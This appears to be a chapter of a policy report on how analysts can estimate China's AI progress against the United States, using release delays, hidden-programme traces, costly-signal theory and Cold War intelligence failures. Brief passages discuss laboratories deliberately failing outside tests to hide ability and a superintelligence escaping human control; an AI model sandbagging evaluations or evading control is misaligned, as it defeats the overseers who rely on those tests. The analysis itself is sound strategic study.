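An analyst can sometimes set an upper limit on the delay between a model's completion and its release by asking it about recent events with its search tools switched off. If a model released in mid-July reliably answers questions correctly about events on 1 April, its developer was still training it then and cannot have held the finished model for more than three and a half months. The test also works on American models, but it cannot be used on a model that the developer never releases.

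### How unequal delays distort the gap

Suppose that a Chinese company develops every ability eight months after an American one, counting from when each company first has it internally. The lag that outsiders measure on released models is

measured lag = internal lag + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

| Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
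| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | None |
| 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The internal lag is eight months in every row. If the American company becomes more cautious and lengthens its delay from two months to six, the measured lag falls by four months, even though the Chinese company has not sped up. Newspapers could then truthfully report that the best Chinese product was closer to the best American one, and readers could wrongly conclude that Chinese research was catching up.

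The lag of three to seven months on general ability in mid-2026 was measured between released models. If American companies held back their models three months longer than Chinese companies did, the lag between their internal models was six to ten months. If Chinese companies held theirs back longer, the internal lag was shorter than measured.

Hospitals preparing for attacks need to know the lag between released models, but a government that wants to judge whether a rival could take the lead needs to know the lag between the models developers have internally.

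### Traces of a hidden programme

A model is easier to hide than the equipment used to train it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that governments can probably see a good deal of each other's projects because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Every visible sign of a secret project also has innocent explanations.

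**Power use.** An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers, networking and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes. Grid data could reveal such a load, but it could also come from a data centre serving customers or a cryptocurrency mine. The daily pattern helps a little, because a large training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while customer demand falls at night. A company can blur the pattern by training when demand is low.

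Satellite images can show a data centre's new halls, substations and cooling equipment, but not whether there are chips inside, and Chinese local governments have built many data centres that nobody needed. Chinese developers also train their best models largely on Nvidia chips abroad, so the site that matters could be a rented hall in Southeast Asia, shared with ordinary customers. In that case, the landlord's records would be more useful than satellite images.

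A surge in chip orders may come from a company preparing a large training run, a company stockpiling before new export controls, or a dealer hoping to resell the chips. Accounting for every chip would expose a secret cluster, but existing counts are much too rough. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is large enough to hide thirteen clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

Job advertisements and pay offers can show what a company wants to build, but they are poor evidence of what it has built, because companies that are behind often recruit most aggressively. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and it still trailed the leaders at the end of 2026.

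**Silence from known researchers.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb, and he was right. His inference was sound because physicists then normally published their results and had no commercial reason to stop at the same time. AI researchers stop publishing whenever they join a company that guards its methods, so their silence is weaker evidence. It would be stronger evidence if several Chinese companies that now publish detailed reports stopped doing so.

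According to a Straits Times headline, China has expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. Curbs that cover several companies could be a sign of a central project, but they also fit Beijing's campaign to keep people and technology in the country, whether or not a secret project exists. As part of that campaign, Beijing ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, and it has investigated other startups that moved abroad.

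The strength of a trace as evidence depends on how much more often it appears when there is a hidden programme than when there is not. Suppose an analyst first gives such a programme a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If power use rises in 80 percent of cases with a programme and 60 percent of cases without one, observing a rise multiplies the odds by 80/60, which raises the chance only to 13 percent. A trace that occurs in 40 percent of cases with a programme and 4 percent without one multiplies the odds by ten and raises the chance to 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why one odd event, such as competing companies sending their best researchers to the same remote site, can outweigh many ordinary ones.

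Traces in the file can also mislead the analyst when they share a cause. Four traces as weak as the power reading would together raise the chance to 26 percent if they were independent. But a single new commercial data centre could produce all four, in which case the analyst should count them as one.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American intelligence had several of these traces in the 1940s and still badly underestimated the Soviet Union. Analysts knew about the Soviet atomic programme and had even learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making the very pure calcium that Soviet engineers needed to produce uranium metal. In 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953.

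The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable. On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The CIA nevertheless repeated its old estimates in a memorandum of 20 September, while specialists were still confirming the source of the dust. President Truman announced the test three days later.

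The analysts had evidence about whether the programme existed but little about its pace. They knew too little about Soviet uranium supplies and reactors, and they did not know how much the Soviet Union had copied from the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on that project, had passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The Soviets still had to build their own mines, reactors and factories, but they could skip many of the choices and mistakes that had slowed the Americans.

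Stealing an AI model would shorten the work further, because the thief would get the finished product rather than a design. The usual traces would be almost useless, since a stolen model needs no new training cluster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

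The CIA's other mistake was to call mid-1950 the "earliest possible" date, which ruled out a test in 1949 even though one was physically possible. An analyst who had given an earlier test even a 10 percent chance would have been less surprised and would have had a reason to look for signs of one. Aircraft were watching for a test only because some officials had insisted on preparing for one earlier than the CIA expected it. A hidden AI model gives off nothing like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test, so the first outside sign of it may be something done with it, such as a cyberattack that no public model could carry out. Investigators would have to rule out a skilled human team before attributing the attack to a hidden model.

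### Who should make the estimate

The same generation had made the opposite mistake about Germany, overestimating a bomb programme that never came close to success. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had led the project to take too little care.

Hastings-Woodhouse uses this history to design an intelligence division for a hypothetical American AGI project under direct government control. The division would track chip smuggling and the power use of data centres, keep lists of the most important Chinese organizations and researchers, and plan for crises such as the theft of a model. It could sit in the Department of Defense, like the former Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military trends. It would be strictly separate from the teams building AGI, because builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify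 going faster.

Separating the division from the builders removes one motive for exaggeration, but an office that studies a threat still gains money and attention when the threat looks large. It also distances the division from most of the people best able to say whether a Chinese method could work, because those who have tried something similar are mostly builders. The division should be able to question them, but it should write down its own estimate first.

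The United States has no such project. On 8 December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work with leading American developers. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), one current and two former officials confirmed the programme, and one of the former officials said that the agency had created a new unit to run it. A current and a former official named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company among the recipients. The current official said that Congress knew about the programme.

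The *Post* could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and none of the companies confirmed the account. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, writes that the briefings reportedly cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies its spies want. She also notes that the *Post* disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI.

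Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the *Post*'s report that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving foreign trade secrets to American companies. Barack Obama put the rule in writing in 2014, after failing to persuade China to stop its industrial espionage. Joe Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated that agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American businesses a competitive advantage. The CIA would not say how the briefings fit with that order.

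Much depends on details that remain secret. A warning that Chinese spies want a certain chip design resembles the briefings on cyber threats that companies already receive. A description of a training method that DeepSeek has not published would be a trade secret. The Biden order restricts the purpose of collection, so the agency could argue that it gathered the material for national security and shared it afterwards. There is a partial precedent from the Cold War, when the agency gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors. But those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI companies sell to the public and compete with one another.

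Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that China was "gravely concerned". In Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026), she accuses American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, and promises to protect Chinese businesses. Her answer gives no information about how advanced Chinese AI is, since Beijing would have objected to the briefings whether they described a strong programme or a weak one.

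### How briefings can bias an estimate

A company that receives secret intelligence may repeat the conclusion without naming the source. Suppose the CIA tells a developer that a Chinese laboratory is close to a breakthrough. An executive then tells a Senate committee that the company's own experts see China closing in, and an official who doesn't know about the briefing takes this as independent support for the CIA's view. If the official initially thought the CIA's claim was 20 percent likely to be true, and the CIA's evidence multiplied the odds by four, the probability should now be 50 percent. Counting the executive as a second, equally strong source would raise it to 80 percent, even though the testimony added no new evidence.

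Companies with a stake in the race choose which claims to repeat, and this can bias the picture in either direction. A company that opposes new rules may pick out news of Chinese progress, while one trying to reassure investors may stress its own lead. Outsiders cannot check a claim that rests on classified material.

Briefings could also influence research. If all the leading American developers learn from them that a Chinese laboratory is betting on one method, they may move researchers to it, and an analyst could later mistake their interest for proof that the method works.

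AI companies know things that the CIA needs. Their account records can show distillation, and their engineers can judge whether a claimed training run is plausible. A government can get most of this benefit by asking questions without sharing its own conclusions. It can put the same questions to each company separately, before any briefing, and include university researchers with no model to sell. It should also record which statements came after a briefing and not count them as confirmation.

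### What Beijing can see

Chinese analysts have the opposite mix of evidence. They cannot download the best American models the way Americans can download Chinese ones, but American companies and their critics publish a great deal. Safety reports describe dangerous abilities, local authorities publish documents on new power lines and data centres, and employees talk to reporters. The Axios article revealed publicly that two American companies had much stronger models they had not released. Beijing may learn more by spying.

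Anthropic's Mythos, a model for cybersecurity specialists, shows how such evidence can cause alarm. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly disabled both models for everyone. Fable soon returned to general use, but in early July only some "trusted" American organizations had Mythos. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China. They had to judge it largely from what Anthropic and Western testers had written about it, and the secrecy made it hard for them to rule out the worst interpretation.

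Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos. His company sells security products to the government, so analysts in Beijing should discount his claim somewhat. Analysts in Washington should do the same with an American developer's warnings about China.

Chinese practitioners may also understand American talk of AGI differently. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection, thinks Beijing rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Chinese engineers may therefore take an American company's prediction of AGI as a forecast about labour, while China's security ministry, with Mythos in mind, sees it as a threat.

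The CIA briefings strengthen the more hostile reading and show that the government wants these particular companies to win. A Chinese analyst could cite them as evidence that the American companies are part of a state programme. That would go too far by the tests applied to China, because the government can brief a company without directing it, funding it or ordering it to pool its chips.

### If China withholds its best models

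Western testers rely on Chinese openness, and Beijing has considered reducing it. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones. Officials also talked about making any leak of secret AI technology a national security offence. Yet company leaders told Graylin in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models. He could not tell whether they were unaware of the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than it sounded.

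The draft that followed on 16 October suggests a narrower plan. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that it would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but would exempt weights that are already public and grant automatic licences for future open releases.

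The draft would therefore not end outside testing, and early practice was permissive too. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit.

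The plan could still make the tests less informative, because officials could stop granting automatic licences for one model without writing a new law. Testers would then have to use the developer's own servers. They could still measure what the model does, but they could not count its parameters or be sure that the developer was giving them the same model it gave its Chinese customers.

The other part concerns cyberattack skills. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua's Chinese service that the draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology for using it to find software flaws. A cautious company might weaken those skills in the version it releases abroad and keep a stronger one at home. Moonshot has reportedly already limited K3.1 Pro in this way. AISI's results would then remain a good guide to what criminals can download,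 but not to what the Chinese state can do.

If a leading Chinese company stopped releasing its models, the measured lag would keep growing regardless of the company's internal progress. The company might be withholding a model too valuable to share or have nothing good enough to release. Until other evidence showed which was true, an analyst should keep the last measured lag, note its date and widen the range around it in both directions.

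## Telling a bluff from a real threat

A developer can boast about a model it has withheld, and a government can hint at a programme that no outsider has seen. Outsiders cannot test such claims directly, but they can ask what someone would lose by making them falsely. Economists and political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to house buyers, job applicants and armies.

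### Commitment, indices and costly signals

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguishes two ways a buyer can fool a seller. He may lie about a fact, such as his income, or insist that he will not pay more than a certain price, although both sides know he could. A claim to be close to AGI is about a fact, while a promise to match whatever a rival builds is about future conduct.

Schelling notes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. A healthy person can have a doctor confirm it, and an honest business can show its audited books. An analyst should therefore ask why a developer that could prove its claim has not done so, though it may have a legitimate secret to protect.

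Promises become believable when the speaker gives up the freedom to break them. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller knows the buyer would rather walk away. But the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A government's promise is similarly weak if it rests on a rule that the same government can repeal.

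The political scientist Robert Jervis, in a 1970 book, distinguished signals, which are easy to send, from indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes indices as evidence that would take too much effort or money to fake, or that is an inherent part of whoever displays it. A minister's speech about AI is a signal, and a country's output of chips is an index.

Jervis also studied how people manipulate indices. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same bombers past the crowd twice, so Western observers overcounted them. A developer can similarly inflate its model's scores by training it on benchmark questions.

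*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) borrowed Jervis's two terms but used "signal" for something a person can acquire at a cost, such as education. Its example shows when a costly signal works. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive in the example, and y units of it cost an able person y/2 and anyone else y. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y* units of education and 1 to the rest, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1.

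The less able will not bother if y* is greater than 1, and the able will if y*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. Everyone would study if the threshold were 0.5, and nobody would if it were 3. In general, a signal separates the strong from the weak when

cost to a bluffer > gain from being believed > cost to an honest party

How much a party must give up to send a signal matters less than the difference between what a bluffer and an honest party must give up. If both would sacrifice and gain the same amount, observers cannot tell them apart, even when the sacrifice is very large.

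For AI developers, a false claim costs more than a true one mainly because it might be exposed. If a claim costs c to make, and there is a chance q that testers will expose a false one and cause a loss L, a bluffer's expected cost is c + q × L. Suppose a false claim would bring in $100 million, releasing the model costs $5 million, and exposure would cost $200 million in lost business. Bluffing is then profitable on average if q is below 47.5 percent. Easier testing raises q and therefore the expected cost of lying, but an honest company still pays only $5 million.

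### Proving an intention

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied the idea to states that want others to believe their intentions. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilization. A leader can also tie hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters or colleagues would punish them for breaking. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though real leaders can still bluff with cheap talk.

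Sinking costs can work as a signal even if the act would cost every state the same, because some states have more to gain from it. A state that cares little about a goal will not spend billions on it, so the spending shows how much the state wants the goal, but not whether it can reach it.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds by asking when the sender pays and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. All four have possible examples in AI:

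| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk: money already spent on a failed training run | Reducible: chips whose cost a company recovers if it delivers the promised service |
| Paid later | Installment: an electricity contract that a company cannot cancel | Tied hands: a deadline that a leader would be punished for missing |

In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high.

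A signal's credibility also depends on who is judging it. In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both of Fearon's signals affected how resolved a state seemed. But how credible the legislators found the signals varied with their views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Two American officials could therefore draw different conclusions from the same Chinese data centre because of what they already believed about China. This would be easier to notice if they had written down beforehand how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

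### From a claim to a probability

Bayes' rule turns those two judgments into a new estimate. If p is the initial probability that a claim is true, and the evidence would appear with probability a if it is true and b if it is false, the new probability is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose analysts initially give a 20 percent chance that a rival laboratory is near the frontier. Out of 100 laboratories in this position, 20 would be near it. The rival then announces a breakthrough. If 90 percent of the 20 laboratories near the frontier would make such an announcement, and so would 60 percent of the other 80, there would be 18 true announcements and 48 false ones. The probability that this one is true is 18/66, or about 27 percent.

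Suppose the laboratory had instead passed an independent test that 70 percent of laboratories near the frontier would pass, but only 5 percent of the others. Fourteen laboratories near the frontier and 4 others would pass, so the probability that this laboratory is near the frontier would rise to 14/18, or 78 percent. A laboratory near the frontier is more likely to make an announcement than to pass the test, but a pass is still much better evidence because few of the weaker laboratories can achieve one.

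The 5 percent figure therefore needs the most scrutiny. If the questions had leaked and 35 percent of the weaker laboratories could pass, a pass would raise the probability only to 33 percent. These figures are all invented, and an analyst would have to estimate the real ones from past announcements and tests.

### What AI claims would cost a bluffer

The acts below run roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. Ranking them by cost would change the order, since a data centre costs far more than an outside test.

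| Act | What it would cost a bluffer | Usual audience | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or target date | Very little, unless someone punishes failure | Investors, officials who allot funds, voters | What the speaker wants people to believe |
| Self-published scores | Little, if nobody can repeat the tests | Customers, investors | Skill at the chosen tasks |
| Capital spending | A great deal of money, but an honest company pays it too | Investors, local and national officials | Resources and commitment |
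| Open weights | Probable exposure, often within weeks | Foreign customers, programmers | The ability of the released model |
| Outside test with private questions | A bluffer would probably fail | Governments, large customers | The ability tested |

**Speeches and target dates.** In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The date passed without such a system, and his AI company kept raising money. Zhipu's founder likewise risks little by saying that the company aims to lead the world. A claim in a share prospectus deserves somewhat more weight, because investors may be able to sue if it is false.

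A precise target is more damaging to miss than a vague one. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, quotes two goals from the Chinese government's 2017 plan. By 2030 China's AI should reach "world-leading levels", and the industry should be worth 1 trillion yuan. Officials can be held to the second goal, but they could declare the first one met on almost any evidence.

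**Self-published scores.** A company can run many tests and publish only the ones it did well on. Moonshot's table of scores for Kimi K3 was therefore weak evidence at launch. It became more useful when the company published the weights, because other people could then repeat the tests. Paying customers can check some of the scores for closed models.

A company that invests its own money probably expects a return, though that return could come from ordinary cloud services rather than AGI, as Alibaba's could. A large state budget is weaker evidence that anyone expects a project to work, because the officials who approve it do not spend their own money and may gain influence from the project's size.

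*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper by Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), describes how centralized states spend against market logic. China pursued its programme to carry water from south to north, at an estimated cost of $62 billion, despite limited economic returns. The financial commitment to Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned city, grew to $1 trillion even as the government scaled the project back. The water programme suggests that Beijing may pay for something unprofitable, while Neom shows that a large budget does not guarantee the planned result.

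**Open weights.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model and find out if it is weak. Open weights are therefore good evidence of what the released model can do, but not of what the developer has in reserve. Publishing also lets competitors offer the same model to customers, so a company with an excellent model may keep it closed. For this reason, an analyst should not treat closed weights as a sign of weakness.

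**Outside tests** are the hardest to fake when the tester chooses the tasks and keeps them private. Testing also has drawbacks for honest developers. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a summary of a report on signals in AI, notes that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. For example, publishing detailed results on cyberattacks could help an attacker choose a model. The tester may also have to withhold evidence, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

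A company that will not let outsiders use its model can instead publish some of the model's output that they can check, such as a new mathematical proof. If the output is dangerous to publish, such as a list of unpatched software flaws, the company can publish a digital fingerprint of the file now and the file itself once the flaws are patched. Anyone can then confirm that the company had the list when it published the fingerprint. Neither method rules out help from human experts, so outsiders would still need some account of how the model did the work.

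### Whose claim it is

A state bluffs when its leaders or officials make a false claim, or arrange for someone else to make it, to change what another government does. When a Chinese company exaggerates, Beijing is not necessarily bluffing. If Moonshot advertises a model as better than it is, the company gains the customers and suffers if they are disappointed. A state-owned newspaper may repeat a company's figures because they are good news, so the repetition is no evidence that the figures are true and little evidence of a plan to deceive Washington.

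The same claim can also reach several audiences. If a founder says that AGI is near, investors may buy shares, a city may offer cheap land and young researchers may apply for jobs. American officials may hear a threat, even if the founder was not thinking of them. An analyst can often identify the intended audience from where the speaker made the claim and what they were asking for at the time.

Beijing has its own reasons to overstate China's progress. If American officials believed that export controls had failed, they might relax them. Overstatement could also win Beijing better terms in a negotiation or impress governments choosing between Chinese and American technology. But it could instead persuade Washington to tighten the controls, so Beijing's motives alone do not show whether it would overstate or understate China's progress.

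American claims about China have audiences too. In November 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Helberg's claim could still be true, but without evidence the public had no more reason to believe it than any other unsupported statement. Obsolete also notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" that month, when the company stood to benefit from policies that expanded American computing power.

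### Reasons to look weaker

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) explains that a strong state may hide its strength to catch the other side unprepared or to avoid countermeasures. For China, the likely countermeasures include tighter controls on chips, rented computing power and access to American models. A company that had trained on smuggled chips would also have to understate its computing power, because an accurate figure could reveal the smuggling.

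American developers also have reasons to understate their progress. A company that admits to a major advance may attract regulation, and it tells its rivals which methods are worth trying. In May 2026, METR criticized Anthropic for a risk report that missed the possibility of a large acceleration, although the omission may not have been deliberate.

If laboratories have reason to conceal their progress, announcing a breakthrough can be evidence that a laboratory is not near the frontier. In the earlier example, 90 percent of laboratories near the frontier would announce a breakthrough. If fear of new export controls cut that to 50 percent while 60 percent of weaker laboratories still claimed one, an announcement would lower the probability that a laboratory is near the frontier from 20 percent to 17 percent.

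Concealment also makes failing a test less informative than passing one, because a laboratory can fail on purpose but can't choose to pass if it lacks the ability. Outside tests are therefore much better at detecting exaggerated claims than hidden ability. With the original figures, a failure would reduce the probability that the laboratory is near the frontier from 20 percent to 7 percent. If half of the laboratories able to pass chose to fail, the probability would fall only to 15 percent.

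Trager's argument also implies that cheap talk can carry some information. A threat may damage relations between two states as a whole, so a state with little at stake has a reason not to make one. By the same reasoning, an explicit official statement from Beijing that it intends to overtake the United States would deserve more weight than a company's slogan, because Beijing would be risking its access to American chips.

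### The missile gap

The American experience with Soviet missiles shows how a bluff can succeed when it builds on a real achievement. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to the next intelligence estimate, in which analysts wrote that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a "crash" basis.

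Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, because no country could put a satellite into orbit without one. But it was poor evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories were making.

In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he later compared Soviet missile production to sausages coming out of a machine. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

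In January 1960, Khrushchev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men because missiles had made many of them unnecessary. He had good reasons to make the cut even without the missiles, since he also wanted to save money and move workers into the civilian economy. So although the cut seemed a more serious risk for a bluffing leader than Khrushchev's other acts, it was not strong evidence that the missiles existed.

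American forecasts for 1961 were far too high:

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Head of US Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | About 250 by the middle of the year, 185 of them on launchers |
| National Intelligence Estimate for 1959 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of the year |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Daniel Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

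The Air Force figures come from the history website Weapons and Warfare, which says that the service's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, also forecast 800 ICBMs by the middle of 1963. His figure of 250 for 1961 includes missiles that were not on launchers. His figure for missiles on launchers, 185, falls within the joint estimate's range, so comparing the 250 with that estimate would exaggerate the disagreement about that year.

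Many people gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and manufacturers wanted the contracts. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, officials sidelined the Army and the Navy, which had argued for lower numbers. Those two services competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had an interest in low estimates. President Eisenhower, who wanted to limit military spending, doubted the gap and had secret photographs that supported his view, but he would not reveal them.

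The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet advances in missiles and space made on estimators, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but its explanation is plausible. Bird and Bird are less protective of the analysts in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA publication. They list biased analysis among the causes, along with Soviet secrecy, deceptive Soviet announcements, poor intelligence collection and the real success of the missile tests.

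### What the photographs showed

From 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union, but they covered too little of it to rule out hidden launch sites. In April 1960 a group of military and intelligence analysts concluded that the only operational ICBM site was Tyuratam, the main test range. This contradicted the official estimate, so the intelligence agencies set up a permanent group to examine every suspected site. About two weeks later the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, which ended the flights. In August a Corona satellite returned the first photographs taken by a reconnaissance satellite.

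According to the Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined Corona satellite photographs themselves in January 1961. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the missile gap. The Soviet R-7 missile needed a large launch site, which should have been easy to see, but the two men found none.

Finding no launch sites in the photographs was strong evidence against a large missile force but much weaker evidence against a small one. Suppose each site had an even chance of appearing clearly, independently of the others. The chance of missing every site would be about 1 in 1,000 if there were ten, but 1 in 2 if there were only one. Analysts could therefore use the photographs to refute Khrushchev's boasts long before they could say exactly how many missiles he had.

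By September 1961 the agencies had enough evidence to lower their numbers. The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), in the version the State Department later published, reports a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The September text does not give that number, so it must come from other or later intelligence. Even with 25, the Soviet Union would have been behind the United States.

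Americans had worried about the wrong missiles, but the September estimate still showed a real Soviet threat to their allies. The new evidence strongly supported the earlier figures for medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe.

In October Gilpatric said publicly that the United States was stronger. Bird and Bird write that the new estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. The Soviet successes of 1957 had also led Washington to begin or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Khrushchev's boasts then helped keep up the pressure for more, so he faced a larger American force than he might have if he had said less.

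An analyst who applied the cost test in 1959 would have accepted that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM and given almost no weight to the claim about 250 rockets. Because a boast that is easy to make can still be true, this would have left a wide range of possible numbers, which only the photographs could narrow.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI capabilities are harder to observe than missiles, which limits the missile gap as a parallel for people who doubt that China is catching up. An R-7 launch site was large and had one purpose, whereas a trained model fits on a few storage drives, and a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries may spend heavily trying to copy an ability that does not exist.

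That article appeared before ChatGPT, and open weights have since made it much harder to bluff about what a released model can do. Khrushchev did not let Americans examine an R-7 missile, but Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, and government testers soon found that it was weaker at cyberattacks than the leading American models. They could also publish the result without exposing a secret source, whereas Eisenhower could not answer his critics without revealing what his spy planes had seen. Cummings's warning still applies to models that developers keep to themselves.

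After Sputnik in 1957, it was a mistake to treat one successful rocket as an arsenal, because Soviet factories still had to build every other missile. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so one real success in AI is closer to a usable force than Sputnik was. An analyst who has confirmed that a Chinese model has a dangerous ability should next estimate how many copies China could run at once. That number depends on China's supply of chips, which it also needs to train the next model.

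## Deciding whether to race on an uncertain estimate

Once a government has estimated its rival's progress, it must decide whether to speed up its own AI development, keep its present pace or slow down. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a simple example. American officials think that a superintelligence they build now would have a 10 percent chance of escaping human control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they regard as equally bad. Officials who put national survival first will build it, even though doing so risks everyone's life. If they lowered their estimate for China to 5 percent, they would wait for the same reason.

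Real governments also choose a pace. Suppose that a government's own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster at the present pace, 18 percent if the government hurries and 4 percent if it slows down. Hurrying also makes it less likely that the rival gets there first, which this government considers as bad as a disaster. The last three columns give the total chance of a bad outcome against three invented rivals:

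| Rival | Chance that the rival is first (hurry / hold / slow) | Hurry | Hold | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4% / 5% / 8% | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| Middling | 15% / 20% / 30% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Strong | 30% / 40% / 60% | 43% | 46% | 62% |

The best choice is to slow down against the weak rival, hold pace against the middling one and hurry against the strong one. A government that mistakes the weak rival for the strong one will hurry, which raises the chance of a bad outcome from 12 percent to 21. Mistaking the strong rival for the weak one is worse here, because slowing down raises that chance from 43 percent to 62.

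But the rival is making the same calculation and may speed up when it sees the government hurry. Predicting the outcome requires a model of both sides.

### A race between two teams

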